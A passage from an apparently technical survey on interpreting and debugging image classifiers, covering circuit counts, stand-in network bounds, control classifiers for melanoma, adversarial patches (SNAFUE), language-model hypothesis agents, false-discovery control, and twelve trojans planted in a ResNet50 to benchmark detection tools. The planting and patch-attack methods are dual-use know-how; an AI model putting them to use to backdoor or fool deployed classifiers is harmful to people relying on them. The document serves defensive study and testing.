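Looking inside the network doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons and connections that reproduces a behaviour on its own. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

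Researchers ran every possible circuit in a tiny network as if it were a separate network, and 85 of the circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the network.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm for XOR and looking for neurons that could be carrying out its steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons and compared the outputs. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each, so two different accounts of the same computation passed a causal test.

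Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

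These results are more damaging to claims about how the network computes XOR than to claims that a circuit is enough to compute it. Each of the 85 circuits is enough, but the 45,543 readings can't all be correct about how the network does it. Choosing the simplest circuit doesn't help much, because several may be equally simple, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation.

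*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the kinds of explanation allowed when there is too little evidence to choose between them. When the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour, the paper recommends testing the network further, usually through more targeted interventions.

Nobody has counted circuits in this way in a large model, so the numbers may not hold there. An engineer doesn't need a unique explanation to repair a network, as long as changing the circuit has the predicted effect on new inputs and no other circuit then takes over its role.

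### A formal test for stand-in networks

Researchers often explain a language model using a simpler network that stands in for part of it. Common stand-ins include sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations, and transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation. An explanation based on a stand-in can be false of the model if the two behave differently.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, define how close they must be. Let *Z* be a region of possible activations around those of a given sentence, meant to cover versions of the sentence with synonyms. A sparse autoencoder is *δ*-equivalent to the model on *Z* if, for every *z* in *Z*,

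‖*z* − SAE(*z*)‖∞ ≤ *δ*

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest error in any single activation. If the activations are (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and the autoencoder returns (1.9, −0.8, 0.5), the errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0, so the largest is 0.2. For a transcoder, the errors are the differences between its output and the output of the layer it imitates. The stand-in counts as faithful if *δ* is small enough, but the definition sets no fixed limit.

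The main formal result is a soundness proposition for the paper's algorithm. If *Z* is a box, meaning that each activation has its own lower and upper limit, the algorithm can prove that the error stays below *δ* throughout the box. It calculates a range that includes every possible output, so it can't prove a false bound. The range may be too wide, in which case the algorithm can fail to prove a true bound. A proof-checking program verified the steps that the paper adds to existing methods.

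An attack that searches for large errors gives a lower limit on the worst error, and the proof gives an upper limit. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, both limits rose in the later layers. Because the lower limit rose too, the stand-ins there are less accurate, and the increase isn't just a weakness of the proof method.

A second bound concerns the features that a person would read. Take the 20 most active features for a sentence. One of them is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 other features could ever exceed its lowest possible value in the box. If *s* of the 20 pass this test, the guaranteed overlap between the old and new lists, measured as shared features divided by all features in either list, is

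*s* / (40 − *s*)

Even after Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's autoencoder, only two or three of the top 20 features passed, so the guaranteed overlap was only 0.05 to 0.08. In their attacks on the original autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym cut the overlap in the worst layer to 0.27, or about eight or nine shared features, and a full paraphrase cut it to 0.05, or about two.

Retraining helped more with the error itself. The researchers added a penalty for large worst-case errors, which reduced the certified limit at one layer by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder also had 81% fewer active features, with an average of 13.9.

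Several facts limit what we can conclude from the lost features. GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the smallest rewordings, so some features ought to change. The region may also contain activations that no real sentence produces. In the paper's most striking example, features about biology disappear from a request to culture a sample in a laboratory. This example came from a search of the region for a point that suppressed those features, so it does not show that the reworded sentence would suppress them too.

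A small *δ* also doesn't show that the features have the right names, or that the list includes every feature that matters. So far the method covers one layer at a time, and the regions that Ladner and Althoff can verify are still too small to link the layers into a proof about a whole model.

### Equally accurate networks with different reasons

A Rashomon set is the set of all models that perform about equally well on a task. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. Formally, the set contains every model whose loss, or total error, is at most *ε* above that of a good reference model.

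In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for members of this set that use different concepts. A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of concepts from an image, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The researchers trained ten of these models together. The models shared one large, fixed network, and each had its own small set of adjustable weights. Training rewarded accuracy and penalised models for making similar concept predictions. With *ε* = 0.03, a model could be about 1.5 percentage points worse than the reference on both labels and concepts.

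The table lists the main concepts that, according to the paper, five of the models used to recognise beavers. "Absent" means that the model detected that the animal or scene lacked the concept.

| Model | Concepts present | Concepts absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A few physical traits | Flying, meat, stripes, desert |
| 1 | Chewing teeth, small size | Desert, bush |
| 2 | Speed, paws | Tusks, orange colour |
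| 3 | Timidity | Hands, slowness |
| 4 | A few physical traits | Orange colour, trees, long neck |

The paper treats these absences as evidence for "beaver", but its signs seem to be reversed. A concept's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight. An absent concept has a negative value, so its absence supports the label only if the weight is also negative, but the paper's colour key requires a positive weight. The key also marks model 3's use of "jungle" as spurious, although by the formula the absence of jungle supports "beaver", which is reasonable. The models clearly use different concepts, but an engineer should recalculate the signs before acting on any of them.

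Feng and colleagues trained these models to differ, but ordinary retraining also produces variety, though less of it. They counted how many different concepts appeared in the top ten of at least one of ten models. The count would be 10 if all ten models had the same top ten. It was 59 for the models trained to differ and 43 for models trained separately from random starting weights. On a skin-lesion dataset, the counts were 57 and 36.

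Differences between types of model can be larger still. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 tabular datasets. In 35.4% of comparisons between models that made the same predictions, their SHAP rankings of the features had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed on the rankings, but decision-tree models often disagreed with linear models. The paper describes a defendant whom both types rate as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age.

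SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs and the data used for comparison, so two models with different SHAP values must give different outputs on some inputs. The models in these pairs may give different scores that lead to the same yes-or-no decision, or different decisions on inputs outside the test set. An engineer with both models can search for inputs where their outputs differ, which are good places to look for a vulnerability.

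More training data makes explanations of different models more alike, but may not remove the differences. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) found that explanations varied widely when models were trained on fewer than 128 examples and gradually converged with more. Thackshanaramana argues that a gap between explanations of tree-based and linear models remains at any sample size if the features interact.

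An engineer with several accurate models can choose between them. If one relies on "jungle" to recognise deer, another may do equally well without it. On photographs of faces, ten equally accurate models ranged from 0.001 to 0.059 on a measure of unequal treatment between groups, so the engineer could pick the fairest. But with enough models to choose from, one will look good by luck. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest setting the selection criteria in advance, applying them to held-out data and reporting the models not chosen.

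### Planted shortcuts and missed warnings

Control classifiers are the best test of whether an explanation method gives true explanations. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted three shortcuts in training images, which were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, and each appeared in only one class.

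Planting a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a network learns it, so the researchers measured whether each network had. They added the shortcut to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how often its answer changed to the planted class. If this happened more than 85% of the time, they treated the network as dependent on the shortcut. For their normal networks, the rate was below 10% for all three shortcuts.

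On hand X-rays with the tag, four types of heat map highlighted the tag fairly well for networks that depended on it. Their similarity to an ideal map, which highlights only the tag, was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is identical. But heat maps of normal networks, which did not use the tag, also highlighted it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

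TCAV raised fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, TCAV's results for dependent and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who hadn't been warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a classifier that relied on one was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without any. The explanations made people less confident, but not enough to reject the classifier. Only people who had been warned and also used TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

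Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, but can't be relied on to find an unknown one. This may be slightly too pessimistic, because the shortcut left some trace even on X-rays without the tag. On those X-rays, most heat maps of networks that depended on the tag were only weakly similar to those of normal networks, by the paper's own scale. An engineer would struggle to use that trace without a normal network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing all kinds of explanation on this task and argues that some kinds may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. Either way, explanations that show no sign of a shortcut are not good evidence that the network is free of them.

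### Control classifiers for melanoma

A planted tag tests whether a method can find an artefact, but not whether it can find a medical sign. Rahman and colleagues therefore built control classifiers for signs on the seven-point melanoma checklist. They used the classifiers to test TCAV and their own method, the counterfactual audit.

#### Seven knobs

The audit uses an image generator with seven settings, one for each sign: pigment network, blue-whitish veil, blood vessels, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures (areas where the lesion has faded or scarred). Few images have expert labels for these signs, so the researchers trained a network on the images that do and used it to label 33,126 others. The generator learned the signs from that network's labels.

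To test one sign, they changed its setting from 0 to 1, kept the other settings, the random noise and the target colour the same, and measured how much the classifier's melanoma logit changed. They repeated this from four starting points: the typical settings of real benign images, those of real melanomas, and two artificial extremes.

At first, about 80% of the generated images in the colour test had colours outside the normal range of real photographs. The researchers traced this to the random noise the generator starts from. Adjusting the noise reduced the share to 7–13%.

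A second, separately trained labeller measured how each knob changed the images. Four knobs (pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation and regression) each increased their own sign more than any other knob did. But they also changed other signs, a problem known as cross-talk. The pigmentation knob raised pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and the blue-whitish veil by 7.2. A classifier that responds to this knob may be responding to pigmentation, the veil or something else that changed with them.

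#### Why the first controls failed

The first two controls were for pigmentation and the veil. For each, the researchers ranked the training images by the first labeller's score for that sign and trained a classifier to separate the top quarter from the bottom quarter. Before running the audit, they decided that to pass, a control had to respond most strongly to its own knob from at least three of the four starting points. The pigmentation control did so from all four, and the veil control did so from none.

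The problem was mostly with the control. The veil is so rare that only 41 of the 33,126 images had a veil score of 0.5 or more, and the median score was 0.0004. The top quarter therefore contained hardly more veil than the bottom quarter (0.33 standard deviations). The two quarters differed much more in blood vessels (1.22) and pigment network (−1.12), and the control had apparently learned these differences. Turning up the blood-vessel knob raised its logit by 4.9, while turning up the veil knob raised it by only 1.2, though the veil knob was also one of the three weaker knobs.

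#### Matched controls

For the next controls, the researchers paired each image that scored high for a sign with a low-scoring image that had the same diagnosis and was as similar as possible in the other six signs. The two groups differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the chosen sign and by no more than 0.158 in any other. A classifier trained on these pairs has little to learn except the chosen sign or something correlated with it. The researchers trained four controls for each of the four better knobs, using two network designs and several random seeds.

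| Controls | Counterfactual audit | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Pigmentation, top against bottom quarter | passed | passed |
| Veil, top against bottom quarter | failed | passed |
| 16 matched controls, first labeller | 16 passed | 11 passed |
| 12 matched controls, second labeller | 12 passed | not tested |

TCAV failed on all four vision transformers and on one ResNet-50 control for pigmentation. This is partly because, after its last layers, ResNet-50 only averages the activations and adds them up with fixed weights. The gradient is then the same for every image, and so is the sign of the derivative, which means the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The comparison therefore applies only to the layers and versions of TCAV that the study tested. Pattern-based concept vectors might have done better, but the study didn't include them.

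A third method, which related the classifiers' scores on real images to the signs in them, also identified all 16 targets. But this was an easy test, because such methods go wrong when signs occur together, and matching had removed most of that overlap.

#### How a method can pass circularly

TCAV passed the test on the veil control, even though the control had hardly learned to detect the veil. This can happen because the control and TCAV's example images rely on the same labels, so any error in the labels affects both. Suppose the first labeller gives higher veil scores to lesions with prominent blood vessels. A control trained on those scores learns to detect blood vessels. TCAV's example images for "veil" are chosen using the same scores, so its veil vector also represents blood vessels. TCAV then reports that the control responds strongly to "veil" and passes, although the test measured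 the control's response to blood vessels.

The audit had a similar weakness, because the first labeller supplied the labels for both the knobs and the matched controls. Rahman and colleagues therefore built new matched controls with labels from the second labeller. All 12 passed, four each for pigment network, blood vessels and pigmentation. Regression had only 37 training pairs, below the researchers' minimum of 50, so that sign remains untested with independent labels.

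The 12 passes amount to three tests rather than 12, because the four controls for each sign learned from the same pairs. The second labeller isn't fully independent of the first either, because both learned from the same expert-labelled images and could share mistakes that come from them.

#### Eighteen classifiers with nothing to find

The researchers also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. These classifiers could not learn what melanoma looks like, so their responses form a null distribution, which shows what the audit finds when there is no real effect.

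The audit still found that a knob had a positive and statistically significant effect in 13% of the tests on these classifiers. The rule for passing controls would have accepted four of the 18 classifiers as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment-network detector. The significance test treated each generated series of images as separate evidence, so a tiny but consistent response counted as significant, and almost any network responds slightly to a darker image.

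The size of a response in logits can also be misleading, because the shuffled classifiers' outputs barely vary. For one of them, the largest effect was 2.3% of the typical value for real melanoma classifiers. When the researchers divided each classifier's effects by the spread of its outputs, the percentage rose to 47%.

A better measure is the margin by which the target stands out:

margin = (effect of target knob − largest effect of any other knob) / spread of the classifier's logits

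If the target knob adds 3.0, the next strongest adds 1.0 and the spread is 2.0, the margin is (3.0 − 1.0) / 2.0 = 1.0. If a shuffled classifier has effects of 0.05 and 0.04 and a spread of 0.1, its margin is only (0.05 − 0.04) / 0.1 = 0.1, although its target knob also ranks first. Of the 24 controls for pigment network, blood vessels and pigmentation, 23 had larger margins than every shuffled classifier. The regression controls had margins close to zero. The researchers chose this measure after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new controls.

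#### What the audit says about real classifiers

The pigmentation knob raised the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on the main dataset (three network designs with five random seeds each), by 3.12 on average. It also raised the logit in all six classifiers trained on a second dataset, HAM10000, by 4.01 on average. Relative to the spread of their outputs, the six main classifiers responded about four times as strongly as the shuffled ones. With only 18 shuffled classifiers, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/19, or 0.053, so the comparison can't reach the usual 0.05 level.

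It is less certain that pigmentation itself causes the whole effect. A later analysis attributed 3% to 18% of it to the veil, and the change in colour contributed about as much as the measured change in pigmentation. Most of the variation in the classifiers' responses remained unexplained. It is safest to say that these classifiers respond to a darker, more pigmented lesion as this generator renders it. A second generator would be a useful check, since all the results depend on this one.

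The regression knob is an example of a finding with a large average effect but weak support. It raised the logit by 2.17 on average in the first six classifiers, but its effect was consistently positive in only one of the six HAM10000 classifiers. Its controls also had almost no margin, and there were too few images to test it with the second labeller.

### A decision procedure

An engineer can combine these checks into four steps for each explanation on the list.

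1. Intervene. Predict what will happen to the output if the feature changes, then change it alone and together with the other suspects. Measure what else changed in the image, as the second labeller did for the knobs.
2. Compare with a null. Run the same test on networks of the same design trained on shuffled labels, and keep the explanation only if its effect clearly exceeds theirs. Where retraining costs too much, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests cheaper comparisons, such as resetting a single block of the network or using a partly trained version.
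3. Repeat across seeds. An effect that appears in only one trained copy can still be true of that copy and may need repair. If it appears in every copy, retraining on the same data will probably bring it back.
4. Use an independent labeller. Someone who did not supply the concept labels, or a model trained on different images, should check that the changed images show the named concept. If the check fails, the network may still respond to the change, but the explanation needs a different name.

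## Turning explanations into inputs that make the network fail

An explanation can be true and still matter little in practice. An engineer may know that the network responds to ink without knowing how many harmless moles it will flag because of ink. To find out, the engineer uses the explanation to predict how it will behave on new images, then counts the network's errors.

Suppose a classifier flags 20 out of 200 new photographs of harmless moles. It flags 110 after the engineer pastes ink beside each mole, but only 24 if she pastes a plain grey patch of the same size instead. Ink raises the share of photographs flagged by 45 percentage points, and covering up some skin accounts for only about 2 of those points. If the classifier had flagged 25 inked moles, the prediction that ink causes the error would have failed, and the engineer could have moved ink far down the list of things to repair.

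Adding a feature and removing it reveal different errors. Adding ink to harmless moles tests for false alarms, while removing it from photographs of melanomas tests whether the network misses cancers it caught only because of the ink. In both tests the correct answer has to stay the same. Ink meets this condition because it doesn't turn a mole into a melanoma, but pasting a dog into a photograph of a cat may not, since "dog" can become a fair answer. An engineer can also start from an expert's rule, such as "ink must not change the diagnosis", and look for inputs that make the network break it.

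### Feature-level adversaries and the copy/paste test

An engineer who has no particular weakness in mind can automatically generate adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. The usual kind changes many pixels slightly, and the change looks like noise, so people learn little from it about what the network responds to.

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, generated adversarial patches that people can describe. They chose a source class, such as "bee", and a wrong target class, such as "fly". They then adjusted the internal activations of an image generator so that it produced a patch with the lowest possible average of

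(error in predicting "fly") + (roughness of the patch)

when pasted into photographs of bees. The average covers many photographs, positions and transformations of the patch, so a patch that worked in only one corner of one photograph would do badly. The roughness term discourages noisy patterns. Each patch covered a sixteenth of the image, which is rarely enough to change a label by itself. When the researchers pasted in ordinary pictures of the target class, the network's average confidence in that class was only 0.2%.

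A person then looks for a visual pattern that the successful patches share. The patches that made the network mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles, which reminded the researchers of traffic lights. They pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, and the network, a ResNet50, went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

This copy/paste test uses a photograph of a real traffic light because a generated patch may fool the network through a pattern that nobody notices rather than through its circles. The photograph is unlikely to contain that pattern.

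The 97% is the network's confidence on one image, not a success rate. The researchers tried up to ten natural patches for this attack and showed the six of 50 bee photographs on which confidence in "fly" rose most. Their example shows that the failure can happen, but not that it is common.

The generated patches also work outside the computer. The researchers printed the ten best of 100 new patches and photographed each beside nine household objects. The network's confidence in the wrong class averaged 31% but varied widely between photographs.

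### Automating the search with SNAFUE

Looking at patches and guessing at traffic lights takes time, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes and nearly a million pairs of them. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, replaced the guessing with a search called SNAFUE. For each pair of classes, it works as follows:

1. Generate ten adversarial patches as before.
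2. Run them through the network and record the activations in its second-to-last layer. These lists of numbers are called embeddings. Do the same, once only, for about a quarter of a million natural images.
3. Find the 300 natural images whose embeddings point in the most similar direction to that of any generated patch. Leave out any image for which the network ranks the target class among its top ten answers, since that image may really show the target.
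4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class at random positions, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target class most.

The embeddings reduce the number of natural images that need the slow test in step 4 to 300, because images that the network represents in the same way as a successful patch are likely to have the same effect.

SNAFUE found working patches for all nine ImageNet copy/paste attacks that the researchers knew of from earlier work. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs, matching each class with the five classes that the network most often confused it with. They measured a patch's success rate as the share of photographs labelled as the target with the patch, minus the share without it. Of the 50,000 natural patches this produced, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%. After the same screening, 10.4% of patches cut from real photographs of the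 target class reached that rate, so patches showing a different object were about two-thirds as likely to work.

The researchers put the number of easily described weaknesses in the hundreds. The closest figure to an exact count is the 963 pairs, about a fifth of the total, whose best patch worked at least half the time. These success rates are probably somewhat high, because the researchers used the same 50 photographs to choose the patches and to test them.

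Some of the weaknesses come from the training data. The network classifies an envelope with a cat pasted onto it as a "carton", and a tandem bicycle with a young child as a "tricycle". Others seem to come from the way the network represents images. For example, black and white birds make it mistake a great white shark for a killer whale. An engineer can probably fix the first type by adding photographs to the training data, such as cats with envelopes, but it is less obvious what data would fix the second.

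SNAFUE works much worse when the two classes have little in common. The researchers tried to make the network label ten kinds of clothing as ten kinds of traffic object, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a street sign could kill someone. Only one of 1,000 natural patches fooled the network on at least half of the photographs, although the generated patches usually did. Either natural objects rarely cause such errors or the search is bad at finding the ones that do.

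### Conceptual counterfactuals

An engineer who already has a misclassified image can work backwards from it. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, calculate which concepts would have to change for the network to get the image right. They start with a bank of concept vectors *v*ᵢ, each fitted to 100 images with the concept and 100 without it. For a misclassified image *x*, they look for the weights *w*ᵢ that minimise

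error(*h*(*a*(*x*) + Σ*w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ)) + *α*‖*w*‖₁ + *β*‖*w*‖₂

The first term is the network's error on the correct label after the concepts have shifted its activations. The other two keep the weights small and push most of them to zero, so the explanation is short. A large positive weight means that adding the concept would help correct the mistake, and a large negative weight means that removing it would. When a network mistook a zebra for an African hunting dog, "stripes" had a large positive weight because the stripes in the photograph were faint.

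The method also limits the weights so that it can't add a concept the image already shows, remove one the image lacks, or add more of a concept than the example images contained. Without these limits, it might attribute a mistake on a photograph of a dog in water to a lack of water.

To test the method, Abid and colleagues trained 20 classifiers on five kinds of animal, planting a shortcut in each classifier's training data. In one, every training photograph of a dog included snow. They then showed each classifier 50 photographs of the affected animal without the shortcut, all of which it got wrong. The table shows how often the planted concept was among the three highest-scoring concepts.

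| Method | Planted concept in the top three |
|---|---|
| Conceptual counterfactuals | 95% |
| Same idea, one concept at a time | 91% |
| CoCoX, an earlier method | 73% |
| Conceptual counterfactuals on a classifier without the shortcut | 4% |
| Three random concepts | 2% |

The 4% matters as much as the 95%, because it shows that the method doesn't attribute every mistake on a dog to snow. But in these tests the planted concept was always in the bank, and in the main test every training image of the affected animal contained that concept. When the concept was missing from the bank, the method returned related concepts instead. The method also uses separating vectors, which can point partly towards other features.

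The method changes activations rather than images, so its output is only a hypothesis. Abid and colleagues tested a network that detects collapsed lungs on 150 side-view X-rays that it had misclassified. "Lateral view" had the largest negative score on every one. This explanation is plausible, since the network had trained only on frontal X-rays. A direct test would give the network frontal X-rays of the same patients and check whether it made fewer mistakes.

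### Hypotheses from a language model

A language model can suggest concepts that are not in the bank. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses one to explain error slices, which are subsets of a class's images on which a network does much worse than on the whole class.

LADDER subtracts the network's average activations on the images it misclassified from its average activations on those it classified correctly. It maps this difference into a space shared by images and text, and retrieves the 100 or 200 closest sentences from captions or radiology reports. These sentences should describe what the correctly classified images have and the others lack. LADDER gives the sentences, but no images, to the language model GPT-4o, which proposes several attributes that the network may depend on. For each attribute, LADDER splits the images into those that seem to have it and those that don't,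 and compares the network's accuracy on the two groups.

The sentences retrieved for a network that detects collapsed lungs often mentioned chest tubes. The network recognised about 98% of collapsed lungs in X-rays with a chest tube but only 31% in those without. Doctors insert these tubes to treat the condition, so the network did best on patients who already had a diagnosis.

The language model can also read other records about the images. From the data stored with a set of mammograms, it proposed age as a possible cause of errors, and accuracy did differ by 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and everyone else.

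LADDER compares existing images instead of changing them, so the 67-point gap may not be due to the tubes alone. For example, patients without tubes may have smaller collapses that are harder to see. LADDER also relies on a second model to judge which images show a tube. *CB-SLICE* (2026) avoids a second model by using concept bottleneck models, but it doesn't help with networks that have a different design.

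#### Agents that run their own experiments

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces SAIA, a language-model agent that can generate and edit images to change one attribute at a time. SAIA proposes an attribute the network might rely on, runs experiments and reaches a conclusion. A separate copy of the language model then describes new images that should get high or low scores if the conclusion is right. If the network's scores on these images don't differ enough, SAIA studies the exceptions and tries again, up to ten times. In one case, SAIA concluded that a network recognised teddy bears by educational settings, but revised this explanation after pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest.

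SAIA also found dependencies that nobody had planted. CLIP recognised teachers partly by their classrooms, and YOLOv8, an object detector used for driving, recognised pedestrians partly by crosswalks. A detector that depends on crosswalks could miss people who cross elsewhere.

The researchers built five models that responded fully only when two attributes were both present, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and five that needed only one of the two. SAIA found both attributes in four of the first five models but in only one of the second five, probably because it stopped once it had found one good explanation. This is the most worrying result, because a network that responds to either an acceptable attribute or a harmful one is of the second type, and SAIA might find only the acceptable one. An engineer could work around this by removing the first attribute found from every test image and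 searching again.

SAIA also did worse on reliances that go against common associations, such as a model that responded more strongly to aprons worn by men.

### Why the tests need new data

A language model can propose 40 hypotheses in a minute. If all 40 are false and the engineer tests each at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, assuming the tests are independent.

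Testing a hypothesis on the images that suggested it makes this worse. Suppose a language model reads about 100 errors, finds that wooden tables happen to be common among them and proposes that tables cause the errors. The same 100 errors will support this even if tables have no effect. The engineer should set some images aside before giving any to the language model, and use them only for the tests. If a language model also writes the test code, that code may load the wrong file. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes a system in which the code physically cannot access the validation file.

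Held-out images prevent this circularity, but some false hypotheses will still pass by chance. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) describes two standard corrections. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false finding by dividing the significance level by the number of hypotheses. At a significance level of 0.05, each of 40 hypotheses must therefore pass at 0.00125. The other correction is less strict and limits the false discovery rate, the average share of findings that are false. It is usually good enough for deciding what to investigate next, since a few false leads only waste time.

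One procedure for this, eBH, measures evidence with e-values. An e-value is like the money a gambler has after starting with 1 and betting that an effect exists. If there is no effect, the expected amount is at most 1, so a large e-value is strong evidence. For *K* hypotheses and a target rate *α*, the engineer ranks the e-values and keeps the top *k*, where *k* is the largest number for which

*k* × (*k*-th largest e-value) ≥ *K*/*α*

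With ten hypotheses and a target of 10%, the threshold is 100. If the largest e-values are 120, 60, 40 and 8 and the rest are smaller, multiplying these four by their ranks gives 120, 120, 120 and 32, so the first three hypotheses pass. The guarantee holds even when hypotheses overlap, as "ink" and "blue colour" do.

These precautions make a large difference. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for patterns in the behaviour of text and image generators, such as prompts for which a generator draws mostly right-handed people. Madras and colleagues then tried to reproduce each finding with 100 new queries. When the language models relied on their own judgement, the false discovery rate was at least 40% for every method and close to 100% for the worst. Using half of the queries for discovery and the other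 half for eBH tests lowered the rate to about the 10% target, but also reduced the number of true findings by 36% on average. A method that adapts to the number of hypotheses actually tested recovered some of these. The rates may differ for image classifiers, but the reasons for testing on new data are the same.

Detecting small effects takes a lot of held-out data. As *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) notes, the smallest difference a test can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many examples.

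### Twelve planted trojans

Researchers need a network with known weaknesses to compare tools for finding them. Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, 2023). A trojan is a planted link between a trigger and a wrong answer. It works like the shortcut in a control classifier, but the tools get no images containing the trigger.

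Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that turned any image into a "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as a jellybean texture. The other four were natural objects, such as a fork that turned any image into a "cicada". The researchers planted them by retraining the network on data in which a small fraction of images had the trigger and the wrong label (one in 3,000 for each patch or style). The patches and styles worked 82% to 100% of the time, and the natural objects worked 31% to 43% of the time.

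They tested nine tools that synthesise or search for images likely to make the network give the wrong answer. Each tool supplied ten images per trojan, and 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows the average share of people's choices that were correct for some of the tools, calculated from the paper's results for each trojan.

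| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-level adversaries | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| The same, with a retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Images that most excite the target class's output neuron | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Ordinary adversarial patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| TABOR, a trojan detector | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
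| All nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

People did best with the images from all nine tools, but the improvement over feature-level adversaries alone was not statistically significant. Different tools succeeded on different trojans in ways that are hard to predict, which is a good reason to use several. When CLIP replaced people in the same test, the results were much worse, and its average confidence in the right option was at most 21% for any tool.

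Given the results for styles, these tools would probably miss a shortcut in medical images based on a pink tint or a change of scanner, because these also affect the whole picture.

The researchers also tested 16 saliency methods, which produce heat maps, on the patch trojans. This task was easier because the images already contained the trigger and the heat maps only had to highlight it. Most methods struggled to beat a simple program that highlights edges, and only occlusion, which hides one region at a time, did so consistently. Synthesis tools were clearly more useful, since they often revealed a trigger without being given it. But their advantage can't be quantified, because the researchers scored heat maps by their correlation with the trigger's position and synthesis tools by people's answers.

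### Planted faults and natural ones

These scores probably overstate how well the tools would find faults that arise naturally. Casper and colleagues point out that trojans are easier to find because networks learn them as unusually strong associations. The researchers also chose triggers that most people would recognise. They gave the tools the wrong class to aim for, whereas an engineer might have to try all 1,000 classes. The test also supplied a list of eight options that included the right one, which an engineer would not have.

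Later benchmarks are larger but not necessarily more realistic. SAIA's main test used 130 models, each of which combined an object detector with a second detector that lowered the score if a chosen attribute was missing. A trained network's output may depend on many weak, overlapping factors rather than a single added rule like this. *GH-ESD* (2025) argues that benchmarks built on artificial correlations don't capture the complexity of real failures. It introduces a benchmark based on errors made by real object detectors and a segmentation model. Experts grouped and labelled these errors by hand.

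Natural faults can be easier to find in one respect. They usually come from the training data, so ordinary images often contain the feature that causes them, as the X-rays with chest tubes did. LADDER could not have found the smiley emoji, because no caption would have mentioned it.

The tools have found many natural faults, including ones involving chest tubes, crosswalks and cats on envelopes. But nobody has a complete list of the faults in any of these networks, so researchers can't count the ones a tool misses.

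## Repairing image classifiers once the cause is known

To repair a melanoma classifier that responds to rulers, an engineer usually has to know which training images contain a ruler and, for some repairs, where it is in each image. Datasets rarely include these labels, but the engineer can get most of them from the faulty network's activations, which differ between images with and without a ruler. Pahde and colleagues base their Reveal2Revise cycle on this way of labelling images.

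### Finding the artefact in every image

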